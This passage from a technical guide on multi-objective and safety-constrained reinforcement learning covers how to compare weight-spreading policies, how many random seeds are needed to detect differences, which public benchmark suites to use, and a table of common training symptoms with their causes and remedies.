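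| Fixed weights, random actions | Infinite | 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Uniform weights, unsafe ones rejected | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Uniform weights, none rejected | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

Random actions produce exactly the same returns as the learned distribution. Spreading the weights is therefore worthwhile for this robot only if someone wants to read or set the weight before a delivery. Rejection loses all the speed, but it is the only method in the table that would meet a floor on every delivery.

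In longer tasks, policies with the same total entropy can behave differently. A meta-policy that draws one weight per 100-step episode, with 0.50 nats of entropy, has the same total entropy as a policy with 0.005 nats of action entropy per step. Random actions at individual steps may cancel out, whereas a weight held for an episode can change the whole route. A fair comparison therefore also includes a policy whose action entropy is tuned to give the same return.

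### How many runs, and on which tasks

Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher will accept. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two methods at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes $16/\delta^2$ runs per method, where $\delta$ is the true difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per method, and a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64.

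Many published comparisons use fewer runs. Felten and colleagues ran each algorithm 10 times on each task, which took about three months of computing. Jiang, Wang and colleagues used five runs, and Al Ozaibi and colleagues averaged three runs in their corridor. Bonin and colleagues used at least 16 for their main claims, with the same seeds for every method.

A claim that the spread does no harm needs its own test, because a few noisy runs will often show no significant difference even when one exists. Bonin and colleagues accept a claim of no effect only if the data rule out a difference of more than half a standard deviation. They also check that the baseline learns the task at all. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives broader guidance, including on tuning and experimenter bias. In a sweep of $\alpha$, this means choosing the value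 on one group of seeds, reporting results from another, and tuning the simpler methods just as thoroughly.

Several public suites provide tasks for such tests:

| Suite | Contents | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| MO-Gymnasium | More than 20 tasks with vector rewards, some with a known Pareto front | Response to weights |
| GraphAllocBench | Resource allocation with adjustable objectives and fronts | Fronts with gaps or dents |
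| MO-Playground | Robot tasks that run on graphics processors | Many seeds at lower cost |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 54 environments with costs, and 16 algorithms to compare | Limits and unsafe episodes |
| safe-control-gym | Control tasks with constraints and disturbances | Safety outside training conditions |

*MO-Playground* (2026) models its tasks on existing robots. MO-Gymnasium tasks have several rewards, while Safety-Gymnasium tasks have one reward plus costs, so testing a spread of weights under constraints may require adapting a task. Kim and colleagues tested on both suites, using MO-Gymnasium to check that their constrained method also worked without constraints. Their method had the lowest sparsity on five of the six MO-Gymnasium tasks, but the highest hypervolume on only three.

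### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are spread out but mutual information is near zero | The policy ignores its weights, or one behaviour suits them all | Compare scores with separately trained policies; add a diversity term only if the scores are worse |
| Behaviour varies but the ordering score is low | Training distorts the weights, for example by rescaling rewards before applying them | Correct the scaling and retest each objective |
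| The policy serves only a corner of the weight simplex well | Training data cover too few weights | Check stored weights; blend relabelled weights with requested ones |
| Average cost is within the limit but some settings exceed it | The limit applies to the mixture | Set a limit for each setting, or reject unsafe settings |
| Costs swing and the final policy depends on when training stops | The multiplier is cycling | Add action entropy or PID terms, or keep a mixture of policies |
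| Hypervolume rises but expected utility does not | The new solutions suit no linear owner, or the reference point exaggerates them | Try other reference points and use the owner's own utility |
| Return falls as α rises but behaviour varies no more | The bonus rewards differences between weights that have no useful effect | Lower α, or hold each draw for longer |
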